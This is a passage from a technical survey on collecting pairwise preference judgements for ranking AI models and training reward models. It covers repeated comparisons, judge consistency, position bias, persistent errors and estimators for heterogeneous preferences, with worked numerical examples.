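The last column comes from a Bradley–Terry fit to the whole dataset. Most of the reduction in answers comes from sorting and stopping early, since quicksort with equal error allowances needed only 11.5% to 29.7% of the answers. Heckel and colleagues' active ranking, which compares items with random opponents, used 52% to 73% of them and agreed less well with the human answers on all three datasets.

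If both cost the same, judging responses to a new prompt improves an estimate of the overall win rate more than judging the same responses again. Suppose one model wins 90% of the time on half the prompts and 60% on the other half, for an overall rate of 75%. A hundred judgements on a hundred random prompts estimate that rate with a standard error of 4.3 percentage points. Two judgements on each of fifty prompts have a standard error of 4.6 points, even if all errors are independent, because they cover fewer prompts. The difference is small, so a second judgement may still be worthwhile when long responses are expensive to generate.

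Roy, Ren and Yu (2026), in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, aim instead to find the best model for each type of prompt. Prompts arrive at random, and their rule chooses two models with probability proportional to p(1−p), where p is the estimated chance that one beats the other on that prompt. With six models, eight categories of prompt and 100 questions from the MT-Bench benchmark, the resulting policy agreed with nearly 80% of human and AI judgements. Choosing models uniformly did only slightly better than guessing. The gap is surprisingly large, since the rule favours even pairs only mildly. A pair with a 90% favourite still gets 36% as many questions as an even pair.

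The rule also did much better than uniform choice on an older set of about 33,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on anonymous responses. But on newer data from the same project, with five leading models and 300 questions, it did no better than uniform choice, and neither approach did much better than guessing. If every pair is almost evenly matched, p(1−p) is nearly the same for all of them, so the rule chooses pairs almost uniformly.

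Roy and colleagues point out that their rule doesn't account for how many times a pair has already been compared. If two pairs are equally close, but one has been compared 100 times and the other 80, it would be better to choose the second until it also reaches 100, but the rule treats them alike.

### What a ban on repeats costs

In many of these trials, the budget determines how much a rule has to repeat. Once there are more questions than pairs, repeats are unavoidable:

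| Trial | Items | Possible pairs | Questions | Minimum share of repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergström and colleagues, simulated X-ray judgements | 200 | 19,900 | 2,000 | 0% |
| Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, largest budget | 100 | 4,950 | 20,000 | 75% |
| Roy and colleagues, MT-Bench | 6 models | 15 | 100 | 85% |
| Webb and Picinali, largest budget | 32 | 496 | 7,440 | 93% |

Like persistent errors, a ban on repeats limits accuracy even if the questioner asks about every pair. Maystre and Grossglauser show that if the average spacing between Bradley–Terry scores stays the same as the list grows, the ban will probably leave a constant fraction of the items in the wrong place. A longer list gives each item more opponents, but most of their scores are too far from its own for the comparison to be informative. If neighbouring scores are 0.5 apart, comparing an item in the middle of a long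 list once with every other item provides only as much Fisher information as seven comparisons between evenly matched items.

Repeated sorting removes this limit. Maystre and Grossglauser prove that combining enough runs of quicksort puts all but a vanishing fraction of the items in exactly the right place. The number of runs in the proof grows with the fifth power of log n, which is about 16,000 for 1,000 items, so the theorem is little help with small budgets. Their experiments used at most about ten runs.

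*Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) gives the most detailed figures for a rule that forbids repeats. The rule, ALEC, is designed to find the best item. It starts with just enough pairs to connect all the items, plus one more, and estimates scores. It then repeatedly compares the current leader with the highest-ranked item that the leader hasn't yet been compared with, updating the ranking each time. Once the leader has been compared with every other item, ALEC moves on to the item in second place. It uses each pair at most once because this is the custom in the field, but Calvo Pascual and Mazurek note that their formulas would also work with repeats.

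Each answer in this study is a ratio, such as "three times as good", which contains more information than just choosing the better item. In the simulations, the logarithm of each ratio has a normally distributed error. The table shows how often each method found the best of 15 items in 1,000 runs. An error of 0.30 means that answers are typically too high or too low by a factor of about 1.35.

| Standard deviation of error | 30 pairs, half chosen by a random rule | 30 pairs, half chosen by ALEC | 45 pairs, two thirds chosen by ALEC | All 105 pairs |
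|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 74.2% | 82.1% | 85.9% | 85.5% |
| 0.30 | 61.4% | 68.2% | 75.2% | 76.1% |
| 0.50 | 43.8% | 56.0% | 65.2% | 67.5% |

With 45 well-chosen pairs, ALEC does almost as well as comparing all 105 pairs. Part of the advantage comes from updating the ranking after each answer. At the highest noise level and with 30 pairs, following the initial order without updating it found the best item in only 49.9% of runs.

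The table also allows a rough test of repeats. Averaging four answers with independent errors halves the standard deviation of the error, so the row for 0.15 also applies when the error is 0.30 and the questioner asks about each chosen pair four times. With 120 answers, four for each of 30 pairs, ALEC would find the best item 82.1% of the time and the random rule 74.2%. Asking about all 105 pairs once gives 76.1%. Under these assumptions, repeats are better than wider coverage if the rule has found the pairs that matter, but not if it has picked them at random.

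Calvo Pascual and Mazurek also tested a rule that stops the comparisons once the estimated chance that the leader is more than 5% worse than the best item falls to 10% or less. With 11 or 15 items, the rule avoided 11% to 36% of the questions that ALEC would otherwise have added. When it stopped early, the leader was more than 5% worse than the best item in at most 9.5% of cases, close to the intended limit.

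### When the simulated judges are unrealistic

Stopping rules like this depend on a realistic estimate of the noise. If the rule underestimates the errors, the questioner can stop too soon, with too much confidence in the leader. When Calvo Pascual and Mazurek set their rule to assume smaller errors, the rate of unacceptable choices rose to about 17% at the highest noise level.

A wrong noise model can also change which rule is best. In Webb and Picinali's simulations, a random mistake sometimes reversed an answer, however far apart the items were. When this happened 30% of the time and the judges' impressions also varied a lot, Sort-MST and the Swiss tournament could do better than Hybrid-MST. Webb and Picinali suggest that noisy answers distort predictions of information gain. Bradley–Terry makes this worse because it treats a surprising result between distant items as strong evidence that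 they are close, even though the result may be a random mistake.

Most of these simulations also assume that each repeat has a new, independent error. If a judge instead repeated the same error, asking about ALEC's 30 pairs four times each would leave the success rate at 68.2%, the same as asking once, while asking about all 105 pairs once would still give 76.1%. The better plan therefore depends on whether a real judge's second answer is independent of the first, which a simulation cannot test.

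## Human judges: does asking again bring an independent answer?

The direct test is to give people the same pair again without showing them what they chose before. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes such a test with the kind of label that developers use to train reward models. People compared two AI responses to queries from their own ChatGPT history, one of which drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again and preferred the same response 68% of the time. They preferred it again 74% of the time if they had first called it "much better", and 59% of the time if they had called it "slightly better". With so few answers, the true overall rate could plausibly be from 57% to 79%. Some of the changes may not have been reversals, because people could also answer "about the same".

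Larger studies have used moral choices. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked 30 people in one study and 82 in another which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They repeated some pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial pairs, people in the two studies departed from their own usual choice 10% to 18% of the time. In the second study, people did so about 1% of the time when almost everyone favoured the same patient. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated six pairs with 404 people over three to five sessions and found that people departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time.

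These figures use a more lenient measure than the 68% figure, which makes consistency look higher. For example, someone who is asked the same question ten times and picks the same patient eight times departs from their usual choice 20% of the time, but two of those ten answers drawn at random match only 64% of the time.

In an older dataset, described in *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016), judges ranked competing translations and sometimes met the same two again. The conference (WMT) published agreement counts with the data. Judges matched their own earlier verdict in 4,519 of 6,712 cases (67%), and different judges matched each other in 57% of 59,335 cases. Judges agreed with themselves more often than with others in all 12 language pairs.

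If all errors were independent from one answer to the next and all judges had the same taste, the two rates would be about equal. The gap of ten percentage points suggests that part of each verdict is specific to the judge and repeats when the same judge answers again. But the judges changed their verdict on a third of the repeats, so much of the noise is new each time.

### How often different judges agree

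Agreement rates in recent studies vary widely. For *ReFigBench* (2026), people compared AI reconstructions of scientific figures. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) includes an analysis of human comparisons of political statements. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) asked people which of two captions fitted its image better. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people judge pairs from HH-RLHF, a widely used set of preference labels for AI responses, and compared their choices with the existing labels.

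| What people compared | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI reconstructions of figures | Different judges, 154 pairs | 59.1% |
| Political statements | Different judges, 140 pairs | 75.2% |
| Images with captions | Eight judges with each other | 95% |
| HH-RLHF responses | New judges with existing labels | 56.1% |
| HH-RLHF responses, original study | Researchers with annotators | 63% |

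Agreement rates depend heavily on which pairs people see. In the caption study, the two items in many pairs differed greatly in quality, which makes agreement easy. Agreement should be much lower under rules that concentrate on close pairs, as most of those in the simulations do, than in a random sample of pairs.

They also depend on how the study treats ties. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), annotators compared 120 pairs of AI answers. Among the five annotators whose judgements the study kept, 63% of disagreements were between one who called a tie and one who picked a side. When two annotators both picked a side, they agreed well. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which also allowed ties, five annotators all agreed on only 42% of 612 comparisons of images by aesthetic quality.

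Agreement between two judges understates how well either of them matches the majority, because both answers are noisy. In the study of political statements, two judgements of the same pair matched only 75% of the time, but always picking the majority's choice would have matched 87% of the individual judgements.

### Error or difference of taste

Low agreement can mean that judges make many mistakes, or that they want different things. For one pair of patients in Boerstler and colleagues' second study, the answers split 53 to 47, so two answers from different people would match only about half the time, as if everyone were guessing. But people gave their own usual answer 86% of the time. Given how much this rate varied between people, two answers from the same person would match roughly 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement was therefore between people with fairly stable views, and asking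 each of them again would not have removed it.

A similar contrast appears in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where annotators rated how similar two AI responses were. Their ratings were stable when a pair came back after a substantial delay with the responses in reverse order, but agreement between annotators on overall similarity was modest, at 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

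*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) reserves the word "error" for mistakes such as slips of attention, and uses "variation" for differences that arise because an item is ambiguous or several answers are reasonable. The distinction is sensible, but consistency alone can't show whether a judge's answers reflect error or variation. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. Both can pass a test–retest check while answering different questions. Clearer instructions would help with this problem, which collecting more answers would not solve.

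### Where wrong answers come from

Repeating a question helps most when the first answer was a lapse. In PRISM, a dataset in which people score AI responses from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who scored the same useless response, which only repeated the prompt word for word, 47 one time and 1 another. The 47 probably came from careless reading, and a second look by anyone would probably correct it. Misclicks seem to be rarer. When Boerstler and colleagues asked people to confirm each choice, they went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

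People change their answers much more often on near-ties. Keswani and colleagues found that answers were less stable on pairs that a model fitted to the person's choices rated as close. Repeating a pair averages out this kind of error too, but slowly.

Some people may have no preference to measure, and averaging more of their answers then gives a more precise number that still doesn't reflect a preference. Another PRISM annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 such cases, in which the same annotator's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points, and classed 25 as answers without a real preference behind them. They selected these cases for their inconsistency, so this count can't be used to estimate how common such answers are. In a broader sample of 683 near-identical pairs, a fifth had scores that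 differed by at least 15 points.

The order of presentation can cause the same error every time. Wu describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. If a judge favors one position and the items stay in the same places, asking again reproduces the error.

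Memory could also make a second answer depend on the first, but people seem to remember their choices poorly. In Wu's experiment, participants chose between two AI responses and then had to justify their choice. On 200 occasions, the next page secretly showed them the response they had rejected. In 91% of these cases they did not object, and they often praised the response they had turned down. Some of their justifications still fitted the original choice, which suggests that some memory of it remained. The page also showed only one response, and people might recognise a pair more easily when they see both responses.

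Finally, nearly all judges may make the same mistake, as with the confidently written but worse proof in the opening section. Another judge with the same time and information is then unlikely to correct it.

### Attention-limited comparisons

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this last problem by adding two terms to Bradley–Terry. The log-odds that a judge prefers the first answer are

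η + β × Δ.

Here Δ is the difference in value that the judge would see after considering everything relevant. The attention multiplier β measures how much of that difference affects the judgement. The default η is a bias towards one answer for other reasons, such as its length, format or position. With β = 1 and η = 0, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

An even split between judges can then mean that the answers are equally good, or that one is much better in a way few people notice. Bradley–Terry treats both cases as near-ties. If judges have no default, repeats can still reveal a hidden difference, but the number needed grows with the inverse square of β × Δ, so if attention falls to a tenth of its previous level, finding the better answer takes about a hundred times as many labels.

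When judges have a default, repeating a pair can make the result worse. Suppose a careful answer is better than a fluent one by Δ = 2, but β is only 0.25 and fluency adds 0.8 to the log-odds of choosing the worse answer. The log-odds of choosing the careful answer are then 0.25 × 2 − 0.8 = −0.3, so it wins 43% of the time. Even if every judgment is an independent draw, a majority of 101 judgments picks the better answer only about 7% of the time. The judgments would also look like independent noise, since two of them would match 51% of the time. If judges paid full attention, with β = 1, the careful answer would win 77% of the time despite the same default.

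In Xing's own example, there is no default, and most judges choose the better answer in every pair. The error appears only when someone fits scores to the labels. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, but judges notice the difference between B and C much more easily than the difference in either other pair. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. If all three pairs get the same number of questions, B wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, so Bradley–Terry ranks B first, and more data of the same kind only makes this wrong ranking more certain.

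In this case, repeating the right pair helps. If the questioner asks about A and B one and a half times as often as about each of the other pairs, the fitted scores put A first again. But this also means the ranking depends on how the questioner divides the questions among the pairs, which would not happen with plenty of data if the Bradley–Terry model were correct.

Some evidence suggests that real votes don't fit a single set of scores. In 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 32 language models, Xing found that 4.2% of the pattern couldn't be represented by any set of scores, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations with only sampling noise. Pooling different prompts and voters could produce the same result, as Xing acknowledges, so the votes don't show how common hidden differences are.

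### How far repeats can go when some errors persist

Human errors are probably a mixture of fresh and persistent ones. Suppose a first answer is right with probability p, and a share s of the errors would recur every time. The judge is then always wrong on a fraction s(1−p) of pairs. On the remaining pairs, the errors are fresh, with an error rate of

f = (1−s)(1−p) / (1 − s(1−p)).

As long as f is below one half, a majority of many answers corrects all the fresh errors and none of the persistent ones. Accuracy therefore levels off at

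1 − s(1−p).

With p = 0.8 and s = 0.5, the judge is always wrong on 10% of pairs and wrong 11% of the time on the rest, so asking the same judge again can't raise accuracy above 90%. The table also includes a case with different judges, which assumes that they have the same taste and that half of the persistent errors are specific to individual judges and half are shared by all of them.

| Answers per pair | All errors fresh | Same judge, half the errors persist | Different judges, a quarter of the errors shared |
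|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% | 88.6% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% | 92.1% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 90.0% | 94.7% |
| Limit | 100% | 90% | 95% |

Even when half the errors persist, the first few repeats still help a lot. Asking the same judge three times removes about a third of the errors, but the gains then fade quickly. Repeats can also create false confidence. If the same judge gives the same answer five times, treating the errors as independent gives a 99.9% chance that the answer is right, but the true chance in this example is 83%.

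We can't tell from test–retest agreement alone how accurate repeats could make a judge's answers. Suppose the judge must pick a side every time. A judge with p = 0.8 whose errors are all fresh would give the same answer twice on 68% of pairs, and repeats could bring accuracy close to 100%. A judge who is always wrong on a fifth of pairs and wrong 28% of the time on the others would also show about 68% agreement, but their first answers would be right only 58% of the time, and repeats could never raise accuracy above 80%. To tell these cases apart, the questioner needs some pairs with a trusted correct answer, or at least answers from other judges.

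### Swapped order, delay and another judge

Swapping the positions of the items is the easiest remedy for position bias. Suppose A is slightly better than B, with a score difference of 0.4, but being on the right adds 0.8 to an item's log-odds of winning. A then wins 77% of the time on the right and 40% on the left. If A stays on the left, repeats will tend to favour B, but with equal numbers of answers in each order, A wins 58% of the time on average. Both kidney studies varied which side each item appeared on, which also makes it harder for people to recognise a repeat. Neither measured how much the swap improved accuracy.

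In *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026), by contrast, the judge was a language model with the randomness in its output turned off. It judged whether two research hypotheses were equivalent. Repeating the question with the hypotheses in the same order changed none of 180 decisions, but reversing the order changed five. Asking that judge again therefore adds no information if the order is the same, and only a little if it is reversed.

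Waiting before repeating a question gives people time to forget their first answer, but there is little evidence on how long the wait should be. Wu's results suggest that people may lose track of their choices even after short gaps. Over longer gaps, their preferences may change. Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to each person's answers in each session and found that agreement between the models fell slightly as the gap between sessions grew (correlation −0.12). An answer that changes after two weeks may therefore reflect a new opinion rather than correct an old error. Hiding earlier answers also seems wise. Wu cites experiments in which secretly swapping a person's choice influenced what they chose later.

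Another judge can catch errors that the first one would repeat. *VariErr NLI* (2024) gives direct evidence of this from a different labelling task, in which four annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another and explained their labels. They then checked their own explanations and each other's. Of the 153 rejected explanations for the label "neutral", 92 had passed the annotator's own check and failed only when the others reviewed them. The translation data also suggest that another judge's answer is less closely related to the first answer than a repeat from the same judge would be. But a second judge may disagree because their taste differs, which matters when the aim is to learn what each person prefers.

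Asking about a new pair can sometimes also check a judge's consistency. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) notes that retesting takes time and money and can make judges careless, and proposes checking instead whether a judge's preferences are transitive. If a judge prefers A to B and B to C, the answer on A and C tests both earlier answers without repeating either comparison. A contradiction doesn't show which answer was wrong, though, and a judge with a consistent bias would pass.

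None of these remedies corrects a mistake that nearly all judges share. Correcting it requires giving judges more time, better information or help finding the flaw, and response times might show which comparisons need this. In a visual task with 25 participants, Xing found that average response times fell from 2.2 seconds when two items were equally good to 1.4 seconds when they differed most. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) compare response times only within similar groups, such as answers from one annotator, because times also depend on the annotator's speed and the task's complexity. Even then, a judge who overlooks a flaw may answer as quickly as one who faces an easy choice.

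## Judges with different preferences: why repeats per person matter

When judges differ in taste, no ranking suits all of them, so the questioner has to decide how to combine their preferences. One common goal is to find the item with the highest average utility across people, where each person's utility for an item is here a number from 0 to 1. Strength of preference then matters, because one person who strongly prefers Y can outweigh several who slightly prefer X. But a single answer shows only which item a person picked, not how much they prefer it.

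### Why one answer per person can mislead

Suppose each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model, so the log-odds that they pick X over Y are β times the difference between their utilities for X and Y. The steepness β, here 5, measures how reliably people pick the item they prefer. If 70% of people prefer X by 0.2 and the other 30% prefer Y by 0.9, the first group picks X 73.1% of the time and the second group picks it 1.1% of the time. X then wins 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.011 = 51.5% of single comparisons, although average utility favours Y by 0.3 × 0.9 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.13.

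Asking more people makes the wrong result more certain. If 10,000 people answer once each, X gets the most votes 99.9% of the time. This happens because the logistic curve flattens towards its ends. The minority's preference is 4.5 times as strong as the majority's, but it moves the win rate only about twice as far from 50%. With a steepness of 1, the curve would be almost straight over this range. X would then win only 47.2% of single comparisons, so the right item would get more votes.

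If everyone preferred X by 0.012, X would also win 51.5% of the time, so no way of counting single answers can distinguish that population from the divided one. Repeats can distinguish them because, if each person answers twice, the two answers match 72% of the time in the divided population and 50% of the time in the uniform one.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) prove in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that this limit applies to every method, and they calculate how much utility can be lost. In their example, a small minority cares only about item A, and everyone else slightly prefers all the other items to A. Suppose the steepness is 5, 11% of people value A at 1 and everything else at 0, and the other 89% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.05. Every pair then splits almost exactly evenly, so one answer per person doesn't show that A differs from the other items. Yet A's average utility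 is 0.11, compared with 0.04 for any other item.

With many items, no method that gets one answer per person can guarantee an average utility within a factor of

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

of the best available. This factor is 2.5 at a steepness of 5 and grows roughly in proportion to β. Several answers from each person could reveal A, but only to a method that uses the links between them. The same limit still applies to any method that gives an item no more than a random chance of winning when it loses to every other item by majority. Fitting one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's answers does not avoid the problem, because, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show, it only finds the scores that best match the overall win rates.

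### How many repeats plain averaging needs

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many answers each person has to give. They study rankings of AI models. Because one person may want short responses for one task and long ones for another, they treat each combination of a person and a task as a separate context. The questioner draws contexts at random, picks a pair of models for each, and asks that person to compare the pair d times on that task. The answers are independent and follow a Bradley–Terry model whose steepness is known and the same for everyone. Utilities lie between 0 and 1 but can otherwise vary in any way across people and tasks. Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between any two models. They look for the smallest d at which some finite number of contexts is enough to recover the ranking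 reliably.

The obvious method estimates the utility difference in each context and averages the estimates. If X wins w of the d answers, the best-fitting difference is log(w/(d − w))/β. This is infinite when all the answers agree, but the true difference is between −1 and 1, so the method limits each estimate to that range.

The cut-off introduces a bias. Suppose the steepness is 1 and someone prefers X by 1, the maximum. The cut-off lowers overestimates to 1 but leaves underestimates unchanged, so the average estimate from 100 answers is just over 0.9. For someone who prefers Y by 0.5, the cut-off rarely matters. If a third of people prefer X by 1 and the rest prefer Y by 0.5, X and Y have equal average utility, but the method puts Y about 0.03 ahead. It would get the order wrong if X were ahead by 0.02, however many people answered. The bias shrinks only in proportion to 1/√d, so the number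 of repeats per person has to grow in proportion to 1/Δ², quadrupling when the gap halves.

### The harmonic estimator

Aiyer and Shao's alternative replaces the logarithm with harmonic numbers, H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, with H_0 = 0. The estimated difference in each context becomes

(H_w − H_(d−w)) / β.

If X wins four of five answers, the numerator is 2.083 − 1 = 1.083, compared with log 4 = 1.386. If X wins all five, the numerator is 2.283 instead of infinity, so no cut-off is needed.

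The formula works because the log-odds of a win probability p equal an infinite sum:

log(p/(1−p)) = [p − (1−p)] + [p² − (1−p)²]/2 + [p³ − (1−p)³]/3 + …

The chance that X wins k answers in a row is p^k, so k answers from the same person are enough to estimate the k-th term without bias. The harmonic formula combines the estimates of the first d terms, and its expected value is exactly the sum of those terms. The only bias comes from the missing terms, which shrink exponentially as d grows, so the number of answers needed per context grows only with log(1/Δ). At a steepness of 1, halving the gap Δ adds about two answers.

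In the example with X and Y, the estimator still needs five answers per person to get the order right. Positive numbers in the table favour X, and the true value is −0.13. The last two columns give the approximate number of people and answers needed for a 95% chance of ranking Y first.

| Answers per person | Average estimate | People | Total answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.0060 | never enough | – |
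| 2 | +0.0090 | never enough | – |
| 3 | +0.0070 | never enough | – |
| 4 | +0.0025 | never enough | – |
| 5 | −0.0031 | 30,000 | 150,000 |
| 10 | −0.030 | 400 | 4,000 |
| 20 | −0.063 | 120 | 2,400 |
| 100 | −0.119 | 50 | 5,000 |

The first two terms of the sum favour X. Later terms favour Y because long runs of identical answers are common in the minority and rare in the majority. Five answers per person are enough in principle, but they leave the average so close to zero that the questioner needs a huge number of people. Asking 120 people 20 times each takes far fewer answers in total.

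The number of answers needed also depends strongly on steepness, which the logarithm doesn't show. For a gap of 0.13, Aiyer and Shao's guarantee requires about 20 answers per context at a steepness of 1 and about 1,200 at a steepness of 5. When people choose very consistently, it takes many answers to tell a strong preference from a very strong one. The example needs far fewer answers because the guarantee covers the worst possible population.

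### The lower bound and the randomised method

Every method needs at least a constant multiple of log(1/Δ) repeats per person. The chance of any set of d answers from one person is a polynomial in p of degree at most d. If two populations have the same average p, the same average p², and so on up to p^d, they look the same from d answers per person. The two populations that both gave X 51.5% of single answers are an example for d = 1. But the utility difference depends on the log-odds of p, which no polynomial matches exactly. Aiyer and Shao use this mismatch to construct, for any d, two populations whose answers look the same but whose average utilities rank the items in opposite orders. The utility gap in these populations shrinks exponentially with d, so smaller gaps require more repeats.

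This limit applies to the largest number of answers that anyone gives, and most people can give far fewer. In the randomised method, the questioner draws a number K for each context before asking anything, with small values most likely, and then collects K answers. The method estimates the first K terms of the sum and gives extra weight to later terms because it rarely reaches them. Its expected result equals that of the harmonic estimator with d set to the largest allowed K. With the settings in Aiyer and Shao's experiments and a steepness of 1, 57% of people answer only once and the average number of answers stays below 2.4, however small the gap. At a steepness of 5, the same settings keep the average below 6. However, the rare long runs carry a lot of weight, so the results are noisier and the method needs more people.

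### Simulations and Arena data

Aiyer and Shao tested the methods on simulated populations with a steepness of 1. One population had five models and two groups with opposite preferences about the closest pair. To create another, they divided prompts from the Chatbot Arena voting project into 30 clusters, fitted separate scores for five language models in each cluster, and rescaled the scores so that neighbouring models differed by 0.005 in average utility. The table shows the smallest number of answers per context, among those tried, that would give the right ranking with unlimited contexts.

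| Population | Gap Δ | Plain averaging | Harmonic | Randomised, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Simulated | 0.015 | 512 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Simulated | 0.005 | 4,096 | 8 | 2.1 |
| Simulated | 0.002 | 24,576 | 12 | 2.2 |
| Arena, actual mix of prompts | 0.005 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Arena, least favourable mix | 0.005 | 96 | 4 | 1.8 |

The methods differ greatly in the hard cases, but with the actual mix of Arena prompts, nobody had to answer twice. Repeats became necessary only after Aiyer and Shao reweighted the prompt clusters, by up to a factor of five, to mislead plain averaging as much as possible without changing the average utilities. This suggests the worst case may be uncommon. However, the scores differ only between clusters, so the test leaves out disagreement between people who ask similar things, and a steepness of 1 makes the problem easier.

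The number of contexts required can also be a serious obstacle. With the least favourable Arena mix and 32 answers per context, the harmonic estimator recovered the full ranking in 60% of runs with 100,000 contexts and in almost all runs with a million. Plain averaging succeeded in 3% of runs with 100,000 contexts and in none with a million. The randomised method succeeded in 64% of runs with a million contexts. That is ten times as many contexts as the harmonic estimator needed for 60%, although the randomised method used fewer answers (about 2.3 million compared with 3.2 million). Real platforms collect few answers from each person. Aiyer and Shao note that a Chatbot Arena dataset from January 2024 had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three per user across all their prompts.

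### If answers are not independent or steepness varies

These methods treat consistency as a sign of strong preference, which is reasonable only if each answer is independent of the person's earlier ones. Suppose that everyone in the X and Y example remembers their first answer and gives it again. Five answers per person then give an average estimate of +0.014, and more repeats move it further towards X. If only some people do this, in the same proportion in both groups, the order is wrong again once they make up 18% of people with five answers each, or 74% with 20 answers each. Human judges do change their answers when a pair is repeated, but some of their errors seem to persist, so a method that relies on a few repeats is fragile.

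The assumption that everyone has the same steepness is harder to check. The minority in the example might pick Y almost every time because they care a lot, or because they judge carefully. If their steepness were 15 instead of 5, the same answers would mean they prefer Y by only 0.3, and X would have the higher average utility. More repeats can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict the same answers. If everyone does have the same steepness, not knowing its value is much less of a problem. The harmonic estimator divides every estimate by the steepness, β, so a wrong value leaves the ranking unchanged, although it affects how many answers the questioner thinks are enough. Aiyer and Shao give every simulated person the same steepness, so their experiments don't test this assumption.

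### Average utility with fewer repeats

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) avoids the need for repeats by assuming that individual utilities vary symmetrically around the average. The item with the higher average utility then wins more than half of single comparisons, so one answer per person is enough to find the right order for each pair. The estimator finds utilities whose order agrees with as many answers as possible, without using the size of each majority. In the X and Y example, a few people are far from the average on one side and many are slightly off it on the other. This violates the assumption, and the sign estimator would choose X.

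Aouad and colleagues tested the estimator on 200 people simulated by a language model from real people's survey answers. Its results differed from the average preferences on about 8% of pairs, compared with 12% for a standard Bradley–Terry fit. It also did better than a method that grouped people using the links between each person's five answers. Repeats therefore seem unnecessary when disagreement is mild and roughly symmetric. It is unclear whether real disagreement is like that, because a language model may make people look more alike than they are.

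*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) uses two answers from each person to estimate how much people differ, and then partly corrects the pooled result. The two answers can be about different pairs, because a trained model predicts how the same person would answer the same pair twice. The correction is an approximation that works best when people differ only moderately. In the X and Y example, the correction gives an equation with three solutions: X ahead by 0.02, X ahead by 0.38, or Y ahead by 0.40.

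Shirali and colleagues also consider having different judges repeat a comparison, with one judge from every type of person answering about each pair. If the method keeps only unanimous verdicts, the log-odds of those verdicts equal the sum of the judges' individual log-odds, and ranking by average utility requires that sum. In the example, a panel of ten would have seven judges from the majority and three from the minority. A unanimous verdict for Y would be about 665 times as likely as one for X, but only about one panel in 10,000 would be unanimous.

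### Is average utility the right goal?

Aiyer and Shao take no position on this. Aouad and colleagues appeal to a 1955 theorem in which the economist John Harsanyi derived a weighted sum of individual utilities from the assumptions that choices under risk are rational and respect unanimous preferences. Shirali and colleagues give a more practical reason. Comparisons reveal only the differences between a person's utilities, so adding a constant to all of them changes none of that person's answers. It doesn't change the ranking by average utility either, but it can change which item is best for the worst-off person. They still call the choice of goal a social and policy question, and note that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

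The main alternative is majority preference, under which X is the right choice in the example because 70% of people prefer it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the difference with five voters. Two rank red first, green second and blue last, and three rank blue first, red second and green last. Most voters prefer blue to either red or green, but standard RLHF almost always chooses red, which nobody ranks last.

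A maximal lottery follows the majority instead. It assigns probabilities to the items so that an item drawn with them does, on average, at least as well as any rival. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), it always picks the item that beats every other by majority, if there is one, and spreads its choice over several items if the majorities form a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves the corresponding result for Nash learning from human feedback, a training method that uses the same idea.

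Research on this goal usually counts a majority of answers, for which one answer per person is enough. Repeats can help find what a majority of people prefer, because people with weak preferences often pick the item they like less. If the 70% in the example preferred X by only 0.1, X would win 43.9% of single answers. If each person answered five times and the questioner counted only the item that person picked most often, X would win 50.4% of the time.

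Majority rule can also be defended in terms of average utility. Gölz and colleagues prove that maximal lotteries reach the best guarantee possible with one answer per person, a factor of 2.5 at a steepness of 5. A single Bradley–Terry fit has a worse guarantee, for which they prove a bound of 6.4. But Khalaf, Wang and colleagues find in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) that maximal lotteries can favour models that do very badly on some tasks or for some groups.

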